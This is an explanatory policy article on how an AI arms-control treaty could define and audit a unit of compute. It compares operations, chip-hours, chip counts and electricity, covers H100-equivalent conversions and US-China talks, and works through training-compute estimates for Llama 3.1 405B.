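# Can AI arms-control verification work without an auditable unit of compute?

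## Why a verifier needs a unit of compute

Arms-control verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. For artificial intelligence (AI), the agreements under discussion would restrict how states and companies build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Many proposals express the restriction as an amount of compute, meaning either the computation that goes into training or running a model or the hardware capacity that supplies it. For example, a party might promise to train no model with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Someone else, the verifier, then has to check whether that state or company, the inspected party, has kept its promise.

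A missile treaty can count missiles, but computation leaves no comparable object to count, and the people who carry it out have reasons to keep the details secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty to secrecy, since states worry that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies worry about revealing the insights that give them a competitive advantage. A total amount of computation is attractive because it reveals much less than the details of the work, though it still reveals something. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that does not commit the UN, independent scientists warn that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information.

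### What training consumes

An AI model is a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the targets, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the difference, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats these steps with the next batch. Training a frontier model this way takes thousands of processors several months.

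Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. One such operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of these operations, such as 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). The processors are AI chips designed specifically for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever it computes.

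Chip-hours and operations are related by the number of operations a chip performs per hour. Suppose a chip has a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that peak (its utilisation). One chip-hour then yields 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^18, operations (FLOP). A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is 10,000 chips for 29 days. At 30 per cent utilisation, the same run takes about 9.3 million chip-hours. A verifier therefore needs to know both the chip's peak rate and its utilisation to convert either measure into the other.

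Running a finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed while the computer passes an input through the model to produce an output. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service produces so many answers that the total can become very large. The same chips do both training and inference, and a chip-hour counts the same for either. Some training also includes inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates trial answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the parameters change in response. Verifying a limit on training compute therefore requires some evidence of what the chips were doing as well as a count of how long they ran.

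### Why compute and not some other input

Inspecting the model itself for the capabilities the agreement is meant to prevent would be more direct. Evaluations do some of this, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to another party. Many properties of frontier models are hard even for their developers to verify, so verifiers have reason to examine what went into the model instead.

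Training an AI model takes data, algorithms, staff, electricity and chips. An input worth counting should be specialised, so that a large amount of it is evidence of AI work in particular, and should have a physical footprint, so that an outsider can find it.

Data does badly on both. Much of the text in a training set is ordinary text with a thousand other uses, and a copy of it fits on storage media that nobody would notice. Algorithms are specialised enough, but a decisive improvement may be a few pages of code, or an idea in somebody's head. Staff are harder to hide than code, and they matter to verification as witnesses. As a quantity to put in a treaty they are poor, since engineers move between AI and other software work, and one team of the same size may run a hundred times the computation of another. Electricity has the opposite problem. A large data centre draws enough power to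 need its own substations and gives off heat that cooling plant must remove, all of which is visible from outside, but a megawatt supplies an aluminium smelter or a web host just as well as a training run. (Electricity may still be a good cross-check on a site that everybody agrees is an AI data centre.)

AI chips do well on both counts because they have few other uses at scale, and thousands of them in one place need a building, power and cooling. The UN board's scientists add that a seller can withhold a chip, unlike a file that is already circulating. They also note that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade.

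These arguments support only the claim that compute is the best available basis for verification, and it may still be a poor one. The same scientists observe that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which defeats a scheme that tracks shipments of hardware. A compute limit may also restrict the wrong thing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concede that even robust proof that a model took fewer than X operations to train would leave open whether the rule addresses the danger that motivated it. A verifier can at most establish whether the inspected party kept the rule as written.

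### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into two tasks. The first is to show that the large-scale uses of compute the inspected party has declared are what it claims and comply with the rules. The second is to show that there are no large undeclared uses. Large-scale here means thousands of AI chips used over several months, so university laboratories and most companies are out of scope.

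The first task is to check whether a particular training run, with particular code and data, produced a particular model, and whether that model has the properties the agreement requires. Harack describes how a verifier might do this without seeing the secrets involved. Both sides inspect a piece of checking code, the inspected party runs it on its private data, and the verifier receives only the result and proof that the agreed code produced it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind. Harack thinks the underlying technology, a hardware feature called confidential computing, is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. For that case he proposes that the hardware produce cryptographic commitments, digital fingerprints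 that fix what the data was without revealing it. Both sides would check these later in a data centre they guard jointly.

In principle, a verifier could confirm that a declared run is genuine without a unit of compute, because that check doesn't require adding anything up. But a fingerprint of one run is evidence about that run only, so it can't show that the racks in the next hall were idle.

For the second task, the verifier has to establish that something is absent, and there is no document to examine. It can instead calculate the total chip-hours available and subtract those the operator accounts for, a method called compute accounting. For example, a data centre with 20,000 identical AI chips has 20,000 × 90 × 24, or 43.2 million, chip-hours available over 90 days. If the operator declares 25 million for a training run, 12 million for customer inference, and 4 million for idle time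 and repairs, 2.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to about a thousand chips working for the entire period.

The subtraction works only because every entry is in the same unit. A verifier cannot subtract "one language model and three months of chatbot traffic" from "20,000 chips". Of the verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the one that relies on sensors such as power meters makes this comparison explicitly. Trusted equipment checks that the declared work is reproducible and that its compute adds up to the total the sensors indicate.

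A verifier would still need to count chips and hours even if security features built into each chip logged everything it ran. The verifier could read the logs instead of relying on estimates, but it would have to check that it had a log for every chip and that no log had gaps. It also needs a count of chips to be confident that there are no hidden data centres, because it has to compare the number of chips that factories made with the number it can locate.

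Human evidence is the real exception. An employee who reports a secret training run, or an intelligence agency that finds one, can expose a violation without measuring anything. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, and consider them the most ready to use because they need no new technology. They also rate their effectiveness as unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they prove. If nobody comes forward, there may have been nothing to report, or the secret may have held. Unlike silence, a balanced account of compute is evidence that no violation occurred, provided its entries are sound. That is a large condition at present, because Baker and colleagues say that many of the technical methods have yet to be built or seriously tested.

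### What makes a unit auditable

An auditable unit is a quantity that the agreement defines in writing, that someone other than the user can measure, and that the verifier can sum across different hardware. "Large training run" fails the first condition because it has no written definition that two engineers would apply alike. The number of operations in a run can be defined precisely, but it is usually calculated from details of the model that only the developer has. Chip-hours are easier to observe from outside, but an hour on an old chip and an hour on a new one are different amounts of computation, so the verifier needs an agreed conversion rate to add up the hours in a data centre that uses both.

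Compute can be quantifiable without having a unit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board supports its claim that compute is quantifiable by citing operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. These are different properties of the hardware, and chips that rank equal on one may differ on another. All three also describe the hardware's capacity rather than its actual use.

The "smallest measurable quantity of training compute" can mean at least three things. It can mean the unit, such as one FLOP or one chip-hour; the threshold at which a legal duty or prohibition begins, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act; or the detection limit, which is the smallest undeclared use that a verification system would reliably detect. For airline baggage, these would be the kilogram, the 23-kilogram allowance, and the smallest excess that the check-in scale registers.

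Confusing them leads to bad drafting. In the data centre above, 2.2 million unexplained chip-hours correspond to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If errors in the verifier's estimates are that large, it can't tell a hidden run of that scale from an accounting mistake. Negotiators could agree to ban runs above a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but the verifier couldn't check compliance at that site by accounting alone. Neither agreement nor a finer definition of the unit would lower the detection limit, because the error lies in the measurement.

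### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have so far agreed to talk. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's term for AI is "super intelligence") to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

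Even that modest arrangement raises a problem of definition. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the two governments' relationship would allow.

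On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state-media account, reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. On 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks contained this understanding, and TechRadar's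 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Measuring chip-hours would not help, because the amount of computation behind a decision does not show whether an officer took part in it.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of direction for him, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, at least on a minimal basis. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, when the interviewer asked what that meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

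None of the reported outcomes of these meetings limits compute or obliges either side to declare its chips or admit an inspector. Compute is instead a point of dispute between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

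## Choosing the unit: operations, chip-hours, chips or electricity

Negotiators can set a limit on compute in arithmetic operations, chip-hours, chips or electricity. A verifier learns less about training from the units that are easier to measure from outside. Operations are the most closely related to the model that the agreement covers, and electricity is the easiest for an outsider to observe.

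### Operations

Training is mostly matrix multiplication, in which the chip repeatedly multiplies an input by a parameter and adds the product to a running total. Chip makers count each of these steps, called a multiply-accumulate, as two operations. A party that counted it as one would declare half as many operations for the same training run, so the treaty should specify which count to use.

The advantage of counting operations is that, unlike with the other three units, the total doesn't depend on how the training run is carried out. A run of 10^25 operations is the same size whether it takes a month on new chips or a year on old ones, in one building or in five.

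The drawback is that the verifier depends on the developer for the total, which usually comes from model details that companies guard closely. Baker and colleagues think chips with built-in logging could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. But they list unsolved technical problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and warn that insecure chips might need replacing.

A count of operations also doesn't measure how productive those operations are, since a better algorithm or cleaner data can produce a more capable model from the same number of them.

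### Number formats and total processing performance

Operations also differ in how many bits (zeros and ones) represent each number. A 16-bit format has 65,536 patterns, an 8-bit format has 256 and a 4-bit format has 16, so shorter formats round more coarsely. Much of the arithmetic in AI works despite this rounding, and developers accept it because a chip can move and multiply more short numbers in the same time. Nvidia's B200 can perform at most about 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 4,500 trillion in 8-bit and 9,000 trillion in 4-bit. At equal utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations would take a quarter as long in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

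An agreement can count all of these operations alike or weight them by bit length. If it counts them alike, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic uses up its allowance in half the chip-hours, on operations that may each be slightly less useful. If it weights them, the same switch doubles the number of operations allowed: a limit equal to 10^25 operations at 16 bits permits 2 × 10^25 at 8 bits. Should 8-bit training turn out nearly as good, the limit has nearly doubled in practice. The right choice depends on how much quality developers lose at low precision, which will change as their methods improve. (The words "floating-point" create a gap of their own, because chips can also do 8-bit arithmetic on whole numbers, which a literal reading would leave out.)

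Peak speeds on data sheets can also be misread. Some chips can skip half of the multiplications if enough values in a matrix are zero and the zeros fall in a set pattern. Manufacturers often advertise the resulting peak "with sparsity", which is typically twice the dense peak, where the chip does every multiplication. An H100's 16-bit peak with sparsity is about 1,980 trillion operations per second, the same as its dense 8-bit peak, so the number alone could mean either. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article about how to compare chips properly, mistakenly lists the B200 at roughly 10,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which is about double the dense rating and close to the rating with sparsity.

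US export rules reduce the dependence on number format by using total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and the 2 converts each of those into two operations. So 2 × MacTOPS is simply the dense figure on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second. For the B200:

- at 16 bits, 2,250 × 16 = 36,000
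- at 8 bits, 4,500 × 8 = 36,000
- at 4 bits, 9,000 × 4 = 36,000

Each halving of the bit length doubles the speed, so TPP stays the same. The same calculation gives about 15,800 for an H100, which matches the marketed figure in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI. Chips are usually designed this way, but they don't have to be. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips run dense 4-bit arithmetic at about three times their 8-bit rate, so their TPP is about 50 per cent higher at 4 bits than at 8. A treaty that used TPP would have to specify which format sets the rating.

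A verifier can add up TPP across different types of chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, totals the sales of 24 types, including Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, by multiplying each type's TPP by the number sold and adding the results. But TPP is a rate, like horsepower, so a verifier who wants to know how much work the chips could have done also needs to know how long they ran.

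### Chip-hours

Inspectors can establish the available chip-hours at a known site without seeing any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. This requires the inspected party to let them in, but not to explain its work.

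Finding out how the operator used the available hours is harder, because the records are in its own scheduling software. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job they run, so that an auditor can check how much compute goes into making models more capable. For a research job, the log would include the owner, the type of chip, the time window, and the code and datasets. A verifier who reads these entries, rather than only the total, could learn the company's research plans as well as its capacity.

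A chip-hour counts the same whether the chip is working hard, waiting for data or sitting idle as a spare. Dean and Larsen partly address this with a separate category for spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use, which makes up 7 per cent of compute in their illustrative disclosure. An obvious way for a state to hide a training run from a rival would be to report the chips as idle. I therefore expect a workable treaty to start from installed chips and require the operator to account for the idle ones, because a treaty that counted only active hours would depend on the operator's word for which hours were active.

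### Chips

A chip count does not include how long the chips run. It is suited to declaring how much hardware each side owns, and a verifier can check part of it against manufacturers' and sellers' records without entering a data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. The count reveals how much capacity a party has, and often where, but almost nothing about its models.

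Counting chips requires deciding which chips count. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued on a podcast that China manufactures 60 per cent of the world's "mainstream chips", maybe more, and could simply combine more of them. ChinaTalk objected that this figure includes the chips in car engines and washing machines, which are no use for training a frontier model, and called operations per second a less misleading metric than a chip count. A treaty that counts chips therefore needs a performance floor. AI 2027 counts only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre of silicon, a threshold just below Nvidia's best chip of 2021.

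Chips above the floor still differ greatly. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Nvidia's planned B30A would deliver half the performance of its B300 at half the price. Under a cap of 10,000 chips, a party that bought B300s would get twice the computing capacity of one that bought B30As, so the cap encourages both sides to buy the most powerful chips available. The treaty also has to define what counts as one chip. A B200 is two pieces of silicon in one package, and Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer.

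### Electricity

Measuring electricity requires the least cooperation. Utility companies have meter readings, and satellite images allow a rough estimate of a site's capacity. A monthly total reveals little about the work inside, but rapid readings taken close to the chips reveal more, so Baker and colleagues would have both sides vet and constrain the sensors.

Power, in megawatts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity, while energy, in megawatt-hours, is the total it has drawn. Either figure may include or exclude cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, for example, discusses an estimate of 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's researchers think this most likely means the peak draw of the computing equipment. They are unsure whether it covers the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which might be equivalent to as much as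 25 per cent of OpenAI's own fleet. Analysts can work with an estimate that leaves these questions open, but a treaty declaration would have to settle them.

The amount of computation per unit of electricity also changes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 each year. At that rate, a fixed cap on electricity would allow more than four times as much computation after five years. Efficiency also differs between chips in use at the same time. At rated power, a B200 does about six times as many 16-bit operations per watt as an H20, the cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export limits.

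A power reading also does not show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart think that a verifier would struggle to tell the two apart if a state were trying to disguise the work, although temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labelled examples. Estimating operations from power draw is a separate problem with its own errors.

### Converting a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents

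Large operators own several generations of chips, often from several manufacturers. To add up their capacity, analysts commonly express each chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, a method it attributes to Epoch AI. The article acknowledges that this method leaves out memory and software, but uses it for lack of a better one.

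Dean and Larsen propose the same kind of unit for company disclosures. Each log entry records the chip type and chip-hours, and the company converts the hours into a single total, which they suggest expressing in H100-equivalents. The company then publishes its conversion ratios along with its compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Because the ratios are public, anyone with the underlying hours can recalculate the total using different ratios. In the copy on their blog, they call the weighted quantity "quality-adjusted GPU-hours" and say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

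The ratios depend on which property of the chip matters. Candidates include arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read parameters from memory for each one. Unless the chip handles many requests together, it does little arithmetic with each parameter before fetching the next, so bandwidth limits the speed. Training usually processes many tokens together and uses each parameter many times per fetch, so arithmetic speed matters more. Reinforcement learning includes both kinds of work.

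Suppose an operator has 10,000 each of the H100, H20 and B200. The table gives each chip's value in H100s, based on the approximate rating in brackets.

| Measure | H100 | H20 | B200 | Whole fleet, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 1.00 (990) | 0.15 (148) | 2.27 (2,250) | 34,200 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.00 (3.35) | 1.19 (4.0) | 2.39 (8.0) | 45,800 |
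| Fastest dense low-precision arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 1.00 (1,980) | 0.15 (296) | 4.55 (9,000) | 57,000 |
| Rated power, watts | 1.00 (700) | 0.57 (400) | 1.43 (1,000) | 30,000 |

Dense 8-bit arithmetic gives the same total as 16-bit because all three chips double their speed. The third row is higher because the B200 has circuits for 4-bit numbers, while the older designs must do the same work at 8 bits. IFP, a US think tank, faced this problem when it estimated that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would shrink the US advantage in compute to somewhere between 6.7 times and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

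The H20 accounts for most of the gap between the first two rows. A fleet of 100,000 H20s equals about 15,000 H100s by arithmetic and 119,000 by bandwidth. Under a cap, a country with many H20s would want them counted by arithmetic, while its rival would want them counted by bandwidth. This dispute could arise under a proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, to hold China's total AI compute to 10 per cent of US capacity. According to ChinaTalk, the proposed formula accounts for memory and network bandwidth, so whether China was over the cap could depend on the formula's weights.

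The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 4.6 when measured by the index and 2.6 when measured by peak 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73 per cent of the total by the index, but 50 per cent by arithmetic.

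The index describes one workload, long agent tasks with 262,000 tokens of context already stored and about 1,000 new tokens per request. It is probably a better guide to that workload than peak arithmetic speed, but it would be an awkward basis for a treaty. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half what the index predicted.

*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out a further weakness of bandwidth ratios. Analysts usually record the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory, which sits outside the processor, but Groq and Cerebras build memory into the processor itself. The essay also claims that an operation in some specialised designs does more computation per unit of data than one on a GPU. This seems to refer to how often a chip can reuse data it has fetched. A multiplication is the same operation on either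 machine, but peak figures can be misleading about how much useful work each machine will finish.

Instead of relying on data sheets, negotiators could time each chip on a standard training task. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, does this, and its results reflect memory, networking and software as well as arithmetic. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software tuning alone raised AMD's results by about 20 per cent and Nvidia's by 20 to 85 per cent, depending on the model and application. An inspected party under a cap would therefore have a reason to tune its software badly before the test. Coverage was also patchy, with only one clean comparison across three types of chip. For a treaty, dense arithmetic ratings are the safer default because both sides can calculate them in advance, and a separate limit on memory-heavy chips could cover what the ratings leave out.

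### What the treaty has to fix in writing

An agreement that limits individual training runs would probably need more than one of these units. It could set the limit in operations, check known sites in chip-hours, and use chip counts to look for hardware that nobody declared. Electricity would serve as a cross-check. Each unit needs its own definitions:

| Unit | Best use | What the text must settle |
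|---|---|---|
| Operations | Limiting a single training run | Whether a multiply-accumulate counts as two; how to weight number formats; whether whole-number arithmetic counts; whether repeated calculations count |
| Chip-hours | Accounting for use at known sites | Whether the clock runs for installed, powered or active chips; how to treat spares, faults and chips that several users share; the conversion ratios |
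| Chips | Declaring stocks and comparing them with production | What one chip is; the performance floor; whether stored and broken chips count |
| Electricity | Finding sites and cross-checking declarations | Power or energy; where the meter sits; whether cooling counts; the period of measurement |

Declarations should stay in the original units, with chip-hours listed by chip type. The verifier can then apply the agreed ratios. If the parties later find a ratio misleading, they can recalculate old declarations without asking each other for new data.

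Someone also has to add each new chip to the conversion table. The inspected party has a reason to rate its chips low. If manufacturers set the ratings, Nvidia or Huawei would have a say in whether its own government is complying. The obvious alternative is a joint technical body, similar to the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, where either side could raise questions about new kinds of weapon. But if the body acts only by agreement, either side can keep a chip unrated for as long as it objects.

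A default rating would reduce the incentive to stall. A new chip could enter the table at the highest dense rating its manufacturer claims, until the joint body had tested a sample. A chip with no published rating, such as one that a company designs for its own data centres, could be given the rating of the most powerful chip already listed, then corrected after testing. Its owner would then usually gain by submitting it promptly. The treaty would need a testing deadline for chips more powerful than any in the table, because this default would underrate them and their owners could gain by delaying. New ratings should take effect at the start of an accounting period, so that they can't put a party over the limit partway through when it has installed no new chips.

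## Counting the operations behind one model

Developers have to estimate how many operations a model took to train, because no instrument measures this directly. They calculate it either from the model's size and the amount of text it trained on (the token method) or from the number of chips and how long they ran (the chip-hour method). Each calculation is one line of multiplication. Most of the difficulty is in getting the inputs right and deciding which work to count toward the model.

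Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is well behind today's frontier, but it is a good worked example because Meta published the figures that both methods need. Developers of newer frontier models rarely publish these figures.

### The token method

Operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, the chip performs one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, for each parameter. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models generate text, counts Llama 3's forward pass this way. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, adds two multiply-accumulates, or four operations, for each parameter. One calculates how much the parameter contributed to the error, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. The chip applies the correction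 only once per batch, and Llama's batches grew to 16 million tokens, so this step adds a negligible number of operations per token.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reports the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

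The formula leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its context. The omitted part multiplies computed values by each other rather than by parameters, so the number of operations it needs grows with the length of the context. Nvidia has published a count for this model that includes it, 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9 per cent above the formula. Nvidia's count assumes 16 query groups (a detail of the attention layers), but Meta used 8. Correcting this reduces the excess to 8 per cent. The count also includes comparisons of every token with all 8,192, although a language model needs only those with earlier tokens. Software that skips the unneeded comparisons does about half as much of this work, which reduces the excess to 4 per cent.

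The error is much larger for long texts. Late in training, Meta raised the context in six stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. At the full length, this part of attention takes 1.6 trillion operations per token if the software skips the later tokens and 3.2 trillion if it doesn't. The formula counts only the 2.4 trillion operations per token for the parameters.

The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on how to count compute under the EU's AI Act, offers the formula only for some large, dense models (in a dense model, every parameter helps process every token). The guidelines seem to define "large" incorrectly, by comparing the number of parameters with one twelfth of the context length. For a context of 8,192 tokens, that is 683, so practically any language model would qualify. The 2020 research that the Commission cites instead uses the model's width, the number of values that represent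 each token. Llama's width of 16,384 is far above 683, but not far above 10,923, the equivalent figure for the longest context.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts rather than dense models. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Parameters in the other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should count only active parameters, those that process a typical token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that estimates compute for a range of open models, uses the active count for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, that gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times as many. The same overcount would occur under a treaty that copied the Commission's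 formula, which uses total parameters, without its restriction to dense models.

### The chip-hour method

Operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Meta's model card, the summary sheet that accompanies the model, gives 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100's dense 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations if they had run at that peak throughout. Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the number of chips and the context length, which gives an estimate of 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

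Meta's percentages are model FLOP utilisation (MFU). To calculate MFU, the developer times a training step, multiplies the number of tokens in that step by the operations the model needs per token, and divides by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. The chip-hour method therefore isn't fully independent of the token method, because a mistake in the count of operations per token carries over into the utilisation figure.

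Chips often do more arithmetic than the model needs. To save memory, training software can throw away intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a formula from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, that includes this factor of eight.

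Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes the repeated operations. With full recalculation it is a third higher than MFU, so a run with an MFU of 42 per cent has an HFU of 56 per cent. For Llama the two should be nearly the same over most of the run, because Meta trained on 8,000-token sequences without recalculating. The Commission's version of the chip-hour formula uses the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. The Commission excludes recalculation elsewhere, which implies MFU. The "GPU utilisation" displayed by monitoring software is often the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all, and can be close to 100 per cent with an MFU of 40 per cent.

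A verifier can't safely assume a typical utilisation. When Nvidia benchmarked the same model on 576 to 2,304 H100s, it achieved 54 to 55 per cent of peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Applied to Meta's chip-hours, that would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations. The verifier also needs to know the number format. The H100's peak doubles in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's utilisation fell to about 43 per cent of that higher peak, but 576 chips would process a trillion tokens in 62 days instead of 98.

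### Why the results for Llama differ

The chip-hour method gives a total 10 to 25 per cent higher than the token method. The two would agree exactly if Meta's average utilisation over all the hours on the model card were 34.5 per cent.

Lost time could explain most of the difference. Over one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, and faulty hardware caused most of those. It still spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training. The MFU figures presumably cover only the time the chips were training, whereas the model card's hours are the total GPU time required. If a tenth of those hours were lost time, the chip-hour estimate drops to between 3.8 and 4.2 × 10^25, which overlaps with the token method's result.

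But there are other possible explanations. If Meta included attention when it calculated MFU, as Nvidia does, that would explain another 4 to 8 per cent. Meta describes the extension to longer contexts, which used about 800 billion tokens, as a stage that followed the training on 15.6 trillion. It would add between 1.9 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^24 operations, or 5 to 12 per cent. The hours may also include fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, while Meta's token count covers only pre-training.

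Together, these explanations could account for more than the gap, so they can't all apply in full, and Meta hasn't published enough to show how much each contributes. The Commission would accept either result. It lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A company could report 7.7 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true total was 10^25. That may be tolerable for a regulator who wants to know roughly which models are large, but in a treaty between rivals, each side would suspect the other of always erring downwards.

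One of the Commission's own examples has a far larger discrepancy. Its guidelines estimate the compute behind eight unnamed small models. Model H, a language model with a billion parameters, took 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 operations by assuming 50 per cent utilisation. By the token method, a model of that size would have needed 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times the highest count among the other language models on the list. *UberWeb* puts Llama 3.2 1B, which may be the same model, at 5.4 × 10^22 operations, one twelfth of the Commission's figure. The real utilisation may have been very low, or many of the hours may have gone on running larger models so that the small one could learn from their outputs. Whatever the reason, an assumed utilisation can produce an error far outside the 30 per cent margin.

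### What belongs in the total

Pre-training is only part of the compute behind a model, and what else to include can matter more than the choice of counting method. Under the Commission's rules, a provider deciding whether a model belongs in the AI Act's strictest class, which begins at 10^25 operations, counts all the compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For other models, the provider counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. In both cases, every operation counts equally, whatever its number format.

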